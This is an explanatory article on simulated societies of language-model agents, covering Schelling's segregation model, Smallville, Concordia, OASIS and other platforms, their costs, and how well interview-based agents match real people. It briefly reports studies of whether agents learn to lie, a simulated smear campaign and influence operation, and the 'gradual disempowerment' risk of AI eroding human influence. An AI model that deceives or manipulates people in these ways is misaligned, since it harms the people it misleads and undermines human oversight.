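# Simulated societies of language-model agents and what they can show about AI risk

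## What is a simulated society of language-model agents?

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer simulation of a group, such as a town, a market or a social network, in which a large language model decides what each member, or agent, says and does. A large language model is a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing by training on vast amounts of text. Chatbots run on the same kind of model. The model receives a description of one agent's situation and a record of past events, and it returns that agent's next remark or action. The simulation then updates its world, which changes the other agents' situations, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call an agent a generative agent when it also has a memory, plans and a persona (a description of the character it plays), so that it behaves like a believable person.

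The first widely known example, from 2023, had 25 characters in a small town. Much larger ones followed, including AgentSociety (2025), which runs more than 10,000 agents that travel, socialise and take part in an economy, according to the review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025). Social scientists hope to learn about people from such simulations, while AI safety researchers are more interested in what happens when many AI systems interact with each other and with humans. Both groups build on an older method, the agent-based model, and much of the debate about what the new simulations can show began with those older models.

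### Schelling's board

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individuals follow rules and interact, so that a researcher can see what pattern the group forms. The classic example is from *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) asked how far people's individual choices about whom to live near could sort a population into separate neighbourhoods without direction from any law or organisation. He ran the model by hand, with counters on a board.

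Each square of the board is either empty or occupied by a household from one of two groups. A household stays where it is if at least half of its neighbours in the eight surrounding squares (fewer at the edges) belong to its own group. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. Households take turns until none wants to move, and none tries to guess what the others will do.

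A board of sixteen squares is enough to show how the rule works. Households take turns row by row, starting at the top left. If two available squares are equally near, the household takes the one further left.

```
 Start          End

X X O O       X X O O
X O . O       X . O O
. X O X       X X O .
X . O .       X . O .
```

Four of the twelve households are discontented at the start. The O in the second square of the second row has six neighbours, only two of them O's, so it moves one square to the right. The X directly below the square it left has two X's among its five neighbours, so it moves one square left, to the edge of the board. The X at the right-hand end of the third row has no X neighbours, so it moves to the nearest square that suits it, which is the one the other X has just left. The O in the bottom row also began discontented, with one O among its three neighbours, but one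 of the two X's beside it has now moved away. Half of its neighbours are now O's, so it stays.

After three moves, every X lives in the two left-hand columns and every O in the two right-hand ones. The share of neighbours who are alike has risen from 55 to 77 percent, although no household asked for more than half. Schelling pointed out that a full board laid out like a checkerboard would also give everyone half their neighbours from their own group, so the preferences did not require separation. The mixture breaks down because a household that leaves takes a like neighbour away from those of its group who stay behind, and some of them may then want to leave as well.

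Schelling's board had 208 squares and 138 households. In the random starting position, about half of a household's neighbours were like itself. Once every household was content, the share was about four-fifths for one group and five-sixths for the other, and the number of households with no neighbour from the other group had risen from 13 to 54. The "mild preference" in this famous result is a wish not to be outnumbered, so that at least half of a household's neighbours are like itself. With that preference, households ended up with at least four like neighbours for every unlike one. When they asked for only about a third of their neighbours to be alike, segregation was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one.

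### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Joshua Epstein, one of the main advocates of agent-based models, turned this way of working into a standard of explanation. His motto, in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999), is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." To explain a pattern, a researcher has to show how individuals who decide for themselves, know only part of the situation and deal mostly with those near them could arrive at it. Proving that the pattern would last once it was in place is not enough.

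A theory can fail this test. Epstein describes a project on the Kayenta Anasazi, a people who lived in Long House Valley in Arizona and vanished from it around 1300. The modellers reconstructed the valley's water table and maize yields year by year, placed simulated households where the real ones had stood in the year 800, and let them farm and move according to environmental conditions alone. The simulated population also collapsed around 1300, but did not disappear. One reading is that the valley could still have fed some people, and that institutions or culture contributed to the Anasazi's departure.

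A simulation that reproduces a pattern is harder to interpret than one that fails to, because many different rules can produce the same pattern. A rule that produces it is therefore only a candidate explanation. Epstein gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, although no fern grows that way. His *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) repeats the point and includes segregation among the patterns that several kinds of agent can produce.

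Schelling concluded that aggregate patterns usually do not reveal individual motives, and one variant in his paper illustrates this. Households in this variant no longer required a certain share of their neighbours to be like them. Each wanted three of its own kind in the eight squares around it and did not care whether the other squares were empty or held members of the other group. The outcome looked much like the earlier one, with just over 75 percent of neighbours alike and 38 percent of households having no neighbour from the other group. Someone who saw only the two finished boards could not tell which population minded being outnumbered and which only wanted some neighbours of its own kind.

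This is also why the model is weak evidence about actual cities. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, object that the model made segregation look like a natural product of mutual dislike and disregarded structural racism, white flight and red-lining (the refusal of loans to whole districts). This seems a fair complaint about how people have read the model. Schelling explicitly set aside organised discrimination and economic sorting, and he allowed that his own mechanism might rank third behind them as a social concern. His board shows that individual preferences alone could produce segregation, but finding out whether they did so in Chicago takes historical and survey research.

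The opposite difficulty is that small changes to the rules can change the large-scale behaviour. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares 54 rule sets based on versions in the literature and sorts them into three classes of large-scale behaviour, according to whether the system goes through zero, one or two abrupt transitions. Modellers often don't mention such details of their rules. Epstein's remedy for competing rules was to study individuals, in a psychology laboratory if necessary, and find out which rule people really follow. This works only if the modeller can write the rules down.

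### When a language model replaces the rule

Critics have long complained that rule-following agents are too simple to pass for people. A household on Schelling's board can only count its neighbors and move. Language models remove most of this limitation. Agents built on them can hold a conversation, refer back to a quarrel from the day before, argue for a policy, and respond to events the designer never thought of.

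*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) keeps the usual grid and movement rule of Schelling's model and changes only how the program decides which neighbours count as similar. A language model makes that judgement instead of a line of code that compares two labels. Any difference in the outcome has to come from that substitution. In a full simulation with generative agents, a language model makes nearly every decision.

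When agents run on language models, the modeller no longer knows the rule they follow. In Schelling's model the rule is "at least half", and anyone can read it, change it to a third and run the model again. With a language model, the researcher can read the instructions given to the agent, but billions of numerical parameters determine how it gets from those instructions to a decision. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), for example, compared language models with rule-based agents in the same game about sustainability. Each rule-based agent had explicit settings for how it produced and when it attacked, so the researchers could trace its behaviour directly to them. The language models had no such settings, so the researchers could not match the two kinds of agent on them.

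Epstein observed that every run of an agent-based model amounts to a logical deduction that a particular pattern follows from particular rules and a starting position. This is still technically true when the agents are language models, but the premises now include all of the models' parameters, which nobody can restate as a claim about how people behave.

Language-model agents add a complication that older simulations did not have. Larooij and Törnberg warn that a language model may reproduce events from its training text, when the researcher wants them to arise from the agents' interaction. That text very probably includes a good deal about segregated cities and about Schelling. If the agents sort themselves into separate districts, the pattern may have come from their interaction or from the model's recall of its training text, and only the first would satisfy Epstein's standard.

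### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

AI safety researchers are interested in simulated societies mostly because of structural risks, which are risks of harm from interactions among many actors, incentives and institutions rather than from one faulty or misused system. Later writers take the idea from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. A summary of the article from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence as an example that fits neither category.

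Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a similar category for harms that arise from the dynamics among many agents, where no single agent is at fault. It adds that such risks are much harder for an AI developer to address, since the remedy is often new norms or institutions. These harms resemble the outcome on Schelling's board, in that inspecting any one household would reveal nothing alarming. Pilditch's *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that simulation is the favoured method for thorough quantitative work on such systems.

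Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one such risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated power grab by AI systems. They say these institutions serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need human labour and thought to run. As AI takes over more of the work, that need disappears and people's deliberate influence weakens. Losses in one area then spread to others, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think the result could be permanent. They base their argument on incentives rather than measurements, and they call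 for research into, among other things, how very large numbers of interacting agents behave.

### Three uses

Researchers use simulated societies for three purposes, which they often mix in the literature. The software may be identical for all three, but the conclusions are about different subjects.

In a human-proxy simulation, the agents stand in for people. For example, if a new policy changes how AgentSociety's 10,000 agents spend their money, the finding is meant to hold for human residents. An AI-population simulation studies the agents as AI systems. The sustainability game, for instance, tests whether language models start lying, and the answer is of interest whether or not people would behave the same way. A mixed simulation contains both kinds of agent. *Emergent coordinated behaviors in networked LLM agents*, cited in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations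 Without Robustness Audits* (2026), simulates an organised campaign to sway opinion online. Some of its agents are the campaign's automated operators, and others play the ordinary users around them.

The distinction matters because a simulation can only be judged against a purpose. Larooij and Törnberg use the simulation theorist Robert Sargent's definition of validity, which requires only the "accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". Taillandier and colleagues also assess simulations by use. They see high value in games and training exercises, where a plausible story is enough, but they think current methods cannot support precise forecasts, such as of an election.

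A common defect in these simulations is that agents with different personas drift towards the same average character. This is a serious problem in a simulated electorate, because the agents agree where real voters would split. But if the simulation is of a thousand AI assistants that all run on one model, the sameness may be accurate, in which case giving them invented personalities for variety would make the simulation worse.

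*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), which places language-model agents in a variant of Schelling's model, can be read as evidence about people or about language models. Its stated limitations include that the agents within each run were all alike and had not yet been compared with human participants. Because of these gaps, the paper provides very little support for claims about how people weigh their own comfort against the common good. The lack of a human comparison doesn't weaken claims about how particular language models behave in that setting, and the uniformity weakens them only if the systems of interest would differ from one another.

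Other defects matter more when a simulation is used to study AI agents than when it is used to study people. A two-year-old language model that reproduces people's survey answers well can go on doing so, but conclusions about today's AI agents drawn from it may already be out of date. A simulation that includes both simulated people and AI agents has to represent both accurately. If the simulated users are more alike or more easily persuaded than real ones, the measured influence of the AI agents on them will be wrong, even if the agents themselves are represented faithfully.

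## How is such a simulation built?

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, a town of 25 characters in the style of the computer game The Sims. Many later systems borrow from it. The town has houses, a café, a bar, a park, a college and a few shops. Each character starts as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy, likes helping people, and has a wife who teaches at the college and a son, Eddy, who studies music. The program splits this paragraph into separate statements and stores them as John's first memories. After that, everything he says and does comes from gpt-3.5-turbo, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time.

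A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so each call must include whatever the model needs about a character's past. If the text gives only the time of day and a description of Klaus, a student, the model will send him to lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. Supplying his whole history doesn't work either, because it was too long for models of the time to process at once and most of it has nothing to do with lunch. Much of the software around the model therefore selects which parts of a character's past to include in each call.

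### One agent's cycle

At each step the game server tells every agent what lies within its field of view. Each item becomes a short sentence, such as "the refrigerator is empty", and goes into the agent's memory stream, a dated list of everything it has perceived or done. (Verbs like "perceive" are shorthand here, and Park and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean to suggest human-like agency.)

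Before the model produces an action or a remark, the program picks out the memories that bear on the moment. It scores each one on three counts:

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory forms. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
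- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both texts into long lists of numbers (embeddings) and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the texts concern the same subject.

These quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1 across the agent's memories and then adds them with equal weight:

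```
rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

score = recency + importance + relevance     (all rescaled)
```

Suppose Maria has only three memories when her friend Isabella, who works at the café, asks her to help decorate it for a Valentine's Day party. The numbers below are illustrative, and each arrow points from the raw value to the rescaled one.

| Maria's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
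|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned up her room, 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Heard about the party from Isabella, 20 hours ago | 0.905 → 0.49 | 6 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.16 |
| Thought about asking Klaus out, 40 hours ago | 0.818 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 1.67 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the ones about the party and Klaus and leave out the cleaning, even though the cleaning is the most recent event. An invitation to Klaus is then an obvious thing for the model to write, and in the actual simulation Maria did invite him.

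A side effect of the rescaling is that a memory's score depends on what else the agent remembers. If Maria also had a memory from two weeks earlier, the recency scores of the newest and oldest memories in this example would differ by about 0.2 instead of 1. Retrieval also goes wrong in ways that resemble human forgetfulness. One agent, Tom, knew that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but was not sure whether there was a party, because the program had retrieved his memory of the planned discussion but not the one about the party itself.

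An agent with only observations struggles to draw broader conclusions from them. When the researchers asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, a version of him without reflection chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program sends the model the agent's latest 100 memories and asks for three questions that they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, and the model draws conclusions from them. The program stores these conclusions in the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

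Planning keeps agents from eating lunch repeatedly. Each morning the model sketches the agent's day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. The program also stores these plans in the memory stream. During the day, it prompts the model to decide whether what the agent has just seen calls for a change of plan. Seeing an easel would not change John's plan, but when he saw his son Eddy walking in the garden, the model suggested that John ask about the music Eddy was composing. The program then rewrote John's plan from that minute on and generated the conversation line by line, retrieving each speaker's memories of the other.

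An action starts as a sentence, such as "Isabella is making espresso for a customer". The program prompts the model to choose the building where the action belongs, then the room, then the object, and moves the character there. It then prompts the model for the object's new state, so the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby agents can now observe this change and respond to it in their own cycles.

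### The party and the election

Park and colleagues let the town run for two game days. They had given Isabella an intention to hold a party at the café, Maria a crush on Klaus, and a man named Sam an intention to run for mayor. They wrote no instructions for spreading the news.

By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy, counting Isabella and Sam. The researchers checked these agents' answers against their memory streams and found the conversations in which they had heard the news. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of 300 possible pairs. Isabella invited twelve agents and five came. Three of the other seven said they had other commitments, including a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

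The result is impressive for a program with no script, since the party could have failed at several points. But it is weak evidence about how news travels among people, because it comes from one run of one town and the language model made the inhabitants unusually agreeable. Isabella received suggestions for a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event at her party, rarely said no, and eventually described herself as very interested in literature. This agreeableness presumably helped the invitations spread. Park and colleagues attribute it to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests.

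Other errors came from the simulated world or from the model's general knowledge. Some agents walked into shops after closing time, or into an occupied bathroom meant for one person, because the text didn't indicate that they shouldn't. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. This is a harmless example of a model recalling its training text, a problem Larooij and Törnberg warn about.

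### What the human raters judged

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of the two days. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Each agent answered with its full architecture, then three more times with different parts of it switched off. A paid worker also watched a replay of the agent's life and wrote answers in its voice. One hundred raters then watched a replay and ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system designed for ranking players of multiplayer games.

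| Who or what answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Paid human worker | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, the three-point gap at the top means that raters would prefer the full architecture to the version without reflection about seven times in ten. They would prefer it to the version with no memory at all more than nine times in ten. The paper also reports this second difference as an effect of eight standard deviations. Those standard deviations measure TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, rather than how much the raters disagreed.

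The study measured believability: raters judged whether an answer suited the character whose life they had just watched. They couldn't judge accuracy, because characters such as Klaus were invented and there were no real answers to compare with theirs. Later work builds agents from interviews with real people, which allows that comparison. Believability and accuracy can differ widely, since answers written by human workers ranked fourth out of five for believability. The workers were not experts, and Park and colleagues meant them only as a basic standard of competence, but a scale on which a language model outscores people can't measure how closely it resembles them.

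Fluency probably explains part of this. In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) cite a version of the Turing test in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time. They argue that people readily attribute thoughts and intentions to anything that writes well, so convincing dialogue is weak evidence that the process behind it resembles a person's.

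### Concordia's game master

Smallville's world was partly conventional software, with a map, a list of objects and a server that moved the characters. Building one for every new study would take a lot of work. In *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) borrowed a solution from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons. In these games, one player, the game master, narrates the world and decides what the other players' characters manage to do. In Concordia, their software library, the game master is a program that runs on a language model.

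A Concordia agent has a memory like those in Smallville and a set of components, each of which keeps a short statement up to date. One component might describe who Alice is, another her plan and another how hungry she is. (The hunger component can be ordinary code that counts calories.) The language model reads these statements and writes what Alice tries to do. That attempt goes to the game master, which decides what actually happens and who notices. In simplified notation, where "~ p(… | …)" means that the model generates the text on the left from the information after the bar:

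```
action       ~ p( … | agent's current state )
event        ~ p( … | state of the world, action )
observation  ~ p( … | updated state of the world )
```

The separation between action and event matters most for what Vezhnevets and colleagues call grounded variables, quantities such as money or votes that the game master has to track exactly. Suppose Alice has three coins and her action is "Alice buys a loaf", but the loaf costs five. The game master looks up her money and writes an event in which she asks for the loaf but cannot pay. She keeps her three coins, and the baker observes a customer leaving empty-handed. Smallville's agents could walk into closed shops because no such check was made before their intended actions became events.

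Everything that is not a grounded variable depends on the game master's language model, whose reasoning is as hard to inspect as the agents'. If that model tends to write successful outcomes, every agent will succeed too often, and the error will look like a fact about the society. Researchers can limit this by simulating parts of the world with conventional code, such as an existing financial or epidemic model.

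The game master can also pass an agent's request to real software, such as a calendar, an email program or an AI assistant. Researchers studying AI systems among people could therefore put a real assistant into a town of simulated users. The library's examples include a mayoral election in which an agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate.

### What ten thousand agents would cost

Simulating 25 agents for two days took Park and colleagues several days and cost thousands of dollars. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one. It warns that even three active Smallville-type agents strain readers' computers.

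The description of Smallville allows a rough estimate of how many model calls one agent's day would require. The estimate below assumes 16 waking hours and a new action every ten minutes, or 96 actions.

| Task | Calls per agent per day | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 24 | One outline, seven parts to divide into hours, 16 hours to divide further |
| Rating the importance of new memories | 125 | 2.5 reflections a day at 150 points each, assuming 3 points per memory |
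| Deciding whether to react | 125 | One for each new memory |
| Reflecting | 10 | 2.5 reflections with one call for questions and three for conclusions |
| Finding a place for each action | 288 | Building, room and object for 96 actions |
| Updating objects and drawing the screen | 192 | Two calls for each action |
| Conversation | 40 | An assumed 20 lines a day at two calls each |
| **Total** | **804** | |

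For 10,000 agents, this comes to about 8 million calls per simulated day. A system that handled 100 calls a second would need 22 hours to process them, so the simulation would run barely faster than real time. The true number of calls could easily be higher, since the table omits those that summarise an agent's memories before it reacts to something. A much simpler design, with one call for each ten-minute action, would still need almost a million calls per simulated day.

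At 2023 prices per agent, simulating 10,000 agents for two days would cost at least 800,000 dollars. Language models have become far cheaper since, but social scientists usually need to repeat a simulation dozens of times under varied conditions, which multiplies the cost. Every large platform therefore avoids most calls to the language model, and how it does so affects what its agents can show.

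### How the large platforms save on calls

AgentSociety expands the simulated town into a city. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) report that more than 10,000 agents had 5 million interactions with one another and with their surroundings, or about 500 each. The agents move about the city and exchange messages, and researchers can survey or interview them as they would real residents. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the simulation's size to spreading the model calls over many machines and controlling the agents' behaviour more strictly than Smallville did. Stricter control makes a run cheaper and more orderly, but it also moves some decisions from the language model back to the designers.

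Piao and colleagues tested the platform on political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and the effect of a hurricane. They claim that the outcomes agree with real-world results, but here too the language model may simply have read about basic-income trials and hurricanes in training. A journal version, published in July 2026, adds urban sustainability.

OASIS simulates social media platforms instead of a place. An agent in the system that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, describe can take 21 actions, which include posting, reposting, following, muting, disliking a comment and doing nothing. Agents never meet in a street. They come across each other's posts through a recommendation system, as people do on X or Reddit. The version for X mixes popular posts from accounts that the agent follows with posts by strangers that match its interests.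 The version for Reddit ranks posts by a formula that Reddit itself has made public:

```
h = log10( max(|u − d|, 1) ) + sign(u − d) · (t − t0) / 45000
```

Here u and d are the numbers of votes for and against a post, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t0 is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 10 net votes ranks level with a post that has 100 net votes and is 12.5 hours older. This step doesn't use a language model, although it determines most of what the agents see.

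OASIS limits computation mainly by leaving most agents idle at each step. A step represents three minutes, so a million agents acting at every step would need 480 million model calls per simulated day. Instead, each agent has a set probability of being active in each hour of the day, based on a real user's habits where data exist. If agents were active in one step out of a hundred on average, the total would fall to 4.8 million. Yang and colleagues also run freely available language models on their own processors and let agents send requests without waiting for one another.

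A program generates most of the million user profiles, because real ones were not available for that many users. It draws age, personality and profession independently, so a judge would be as likely to be 20 as 60.

Yang and colleagues claim to reproduce how information spreads, how groups grow more extreme as they talk, and how people follow the herd when voting on posts, though they report that their agents followed the herd more readily than humans do. They compared the simulated spread of information with 198 real cases from Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. Their experiments on the effect of group size used up to tens of thousands of agents. The software can handle the million accounts in the paper's title, but the evidence that it resembles a real platform comes from much smaller groups.

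Project Sid, which the company Altera presented in 2024, places its agents in the block-building game Minecraft, where they can gather materials, build, and talk to agents they run into. The simulations ranged from 10 agents to more than 1,000. Using an existing game saves the work of creating a physical world. Each agent runs several processes in parallel so that slow deliberation doesn't delay quick responses, which lets it keep up with a game that runs in real time. This doesn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, which may be why the population is smaller than in OASIS. Altera claims that the agents took on specialised jobs, followed and changed collective rules such as taxes, and passed on cultural and religious ideas. These behaviours resemble human history in broad outline, so they are difficult to test against any particular record.

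AgentTorch most reduces the number of answers needed from the language model. In their comparison, Yang and colleagues list it with 8.4 million agents, which represent the residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. They explain that the language model represents types of people, such as people of one sex in one age group, rather than individuals. The model estimates how likely people of each type are to stay at home or go to work, ordinary code draws each resident's choice from that estimate, and infection spreads through a network of contacts. With 100 types, for example, a decision requires 100 answers from the model instead of 8.4 million. AgentTorch's developers tested how well the simulation predicts waves of disease and the unemployment rate.

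Agents in AgentTorch cannot do much of what made Smallville interesting. Two women of the same age get the same probability of staying at home, even if one has just lost her father to the disease, unless the designers make bereavement part of the type. The agents don't hold conversations either. That may be acceptable for an epidemic, where what matters is how many people stay at home, but it would be a serious defect in a study of how a rumour changes as people retell it.

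Platforms have grown further since. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 simulations with 25 million agents in total, an average of just under 2 million each. It also describes an earlier system, Light Society, that passed a billion agents by replacing most calls to a full language model with calls to small models trained to imitate it. At that size, nearly all the agents run on an approximation of a language model, which itself approximates people.

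ABSClaw also reduces the programming work. A researcher describes a simulation in plain English, and a language model assembles it from 26 standard operations, such as sending a message or transferring money, with personas and networks drawn from surveys, censuses and real social networks. When He and colleagues let models write the whole simulator freely, the result depended heavily on which model wrote it. On a 200-point scale, the best and worst of five models differed by 67 points with free programming and 26 with the standard operations. An AI judge awarded half of the 200 points, but its marks agreed well with those of two human experts on a sample. This dependence matters because an incidental coding choice can alter a simulated society, just as a changed rule did in the variants of Schelling's model.

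### Which choices change the outcome

A builder thus has to settle dozens of details, most of which have no obviously correct answer. Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, set out to learn which of them matter. They wrote a small social media simulator, loosely modelled on Concordia, and ran it 595 times with randomly chosen settings. Seven things varied:

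- the number of agents, from 64 to 4,096
- the language model, chosen from four small open ones
- the shape of the network of followers
- whether like-minded agents started out close together in it
- whether agents could see their own earlier survey answers
- whether a biased news account was present
- the mix of personas

In each run the agents produced 2,500 messages. Every 250 steps they answered a question with two options, such as whether it should be legal to train AI on copyrighted material. A run took between 2 and 11 hours on one A100, a processor common in AI research, so the whole study used roughly 1,200 to 6,500 processor hours. The researchers created most personas through extra training on posts by real social media users, whom they had sorted into 25 types.

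The choice of language model had the greatest influence and even affected the direction in which opinion moved. With a model called Minitaur, agreement among the agents declined in 83 percent of runs, by 9.5 percentage points on average. With Google's Gemma, it declined in only 36 percent of runs and on average rose slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. A researcher who had used only Minitaur might have concluded that discussion on social media breaks up a consensus, but the Gemma runs gave no reason to think so. In an AI-population simulation, by contrast, such a difference between models would itself be a finding.

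The choice of language model mattered most, but it accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in how much agreement changed. No other single setting accounted for more than 3 percent. The rest came from chance, the particular question and combinations of settings, some of which had effects that were hard to foresee. When agents based on the model Qwen could see their own survey answers, agreement among them stayed almost level instead of falling by 11 points, but the same change made no difference to agreement among agents based on Minitaur. Seeing their answers also led agents to write about little except the survey topic, which made their posts easier to recognise as artificial. Even changing the order of two candidates' names in a question moved Kamala Harris's support from 52 to 85 percent.

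The extra training on real posts also made a large difference. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues compared it with the cheaper and more common method of describing a persona in the prompt, for example a white man from New Jersey aged 45 to 54. Qwen agents given only such a description began in complete agreement on two of the three questions and changed their minds about a quarter as often as the trained agents. A program trained to spot machine-written threads caught nearly all of the threads from the prompt-only agents and 95 percent of those from the trained ones. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell which agents' opinions changed more realistically.

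The biased news account had no measurable effect, even though the researchers gave it the best-connected position in the network. Such a result is hard to interpret in a simulation of propaganda. A single source might have little power, but Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also consider that the network may have kept the account's posts from spreading.

Agents in larger societies changed their opinions less often, but Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues think this large apparent effect is probably an artefact. They surveyed the agents at fixed intervals, and in a society of 4,096 most agents had hardly read or written anything between surveys. In OASIS, Yang and colleagues report that larger groups showed stronger group dynamics and more diverse opinions. Before treating either result as a fact about large societies, researchers need to check that agents in the large and small runs had the same opportunity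 to act.

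## How closely do simulated individuals match real people?

Smallville's inhabitants were invented, but a researcher who simulates real people can put the same questions to each person and to the agent and compare the answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults. (The paper first appeared as "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People", and its lead author, Joon Sung Park, also led the Smallville study.)

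Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script first asks for the person's life story, then moves on to family, work, health, money and politics. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

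The agents are much simpler than Smallville's, with no plans, surroundings or neighbours. The language model receives a person's interview transcript and a question, and predicts that person's answer. In 2024 the model was GPT-4o, which also received notes it had written earlier about the transcript in the roles of a psychologist, an economist, a political scientist and a demographer. A 2026 revision of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out the notes, which did not affect its performance.

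### What the 85 percent means

The best-known result of the study is that the agents were 85 percent accurate on the General Social Survey. This is a ratio. People don't always agree with themselves, and after two weeks the participants repeated their own answers to 81.25 percent of the questions. The agents matched the original answers to 68.85 percent. Park and colleagues divide the second figure by the first and call the result normalised accuracy:

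```
                      agent's agreement with the person
normalised accuracy = ----------------------------------------
                      person's agreement with own earlier answers

                    = 68.85 / 81.25  =  0.85
```

Out of 100 questions, an agent correctly predicts the person's answer to about 69, while the person would give the same answer again to about 81. Dividing the agent's score by the person's consistency is reasonable, since an agent shouldn't be penalized for missing an answer the person gave on a whim.

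The original figure was slightly too high because the interview had already covered some of the survey questions. For instance, the interviewer asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while they were growing up, and the survey included almost the same question. On that question the agents' normalised accuracy was 1.05, so they matched the participants' answers more often than the participants themselves did two weeks later. Park and colleagues later removed 27 such questions, which lowered the GPT-4o agents' score to 0.83.

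A bigger problem with the ratio is that someone guessing without knowing anything about the individual would score well above zero. Many survey questions have one popular answer, and a guesser who always chose it would be right more than half the time. The revised paper gives the figures for 132 questions that also appear in recent national surveys. The last two columns below are calculated from its averages.

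| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 57.2% | 0.73 | 0% |
| Demographics and political views | 58.6% | 0.74 | 6% |
| Interview | 68.2% | 0.87 | 51% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 71.8% | 0.91 | 68% |
| The same people two weeks later | 78.8% | 1.00 | 100% |

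Predicting the most popular answer for every participant would therefore score 0.73. On this scale, an agent given a person's age, gender, race, ideology and party does barely better than one given no information about the person. Using the interview brings the agent's score about halfway from that of the popular answer to that of people repeating their own answers. This is a real achievement, but a much smaller one than "85 percent accurate" suggests.

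The interview helps partly because it contains the answers to some of the survey questions. The researchers used a model to check 200 of the transcripts and found that they stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another three in ten. One participant had lived on disability benefits for 17 years, which implied that this person had no supervisor at work. The transcripts covered facts about people's lives far better than their political opinions. But even where a transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the interview agents were 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones, and Park and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

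Most of this information survives heavy cutting. With four-fifths of each interview removed at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

### Choices with money at stake

The agents did worse in the economic games, such as the dictator game, in which a player divides a sum of money with a stranger, and the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. The 2024 agents' normalised score was 0.66, and agents built from interviews did not do significantly better than agents built from demographics.

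The revised paper puts each choice in the games on a scale from 0 to 1 and measures the average distance between the predicted and actual choices. With 10 dollars to divide, the interview agents would be off by about 2.80 dollars, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed by 2.10 dollars from one sitting to the next. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did better than GPT-4o on the survey and the personality test, but its simulated players still leaned too far towards whichever choice earned the most money.

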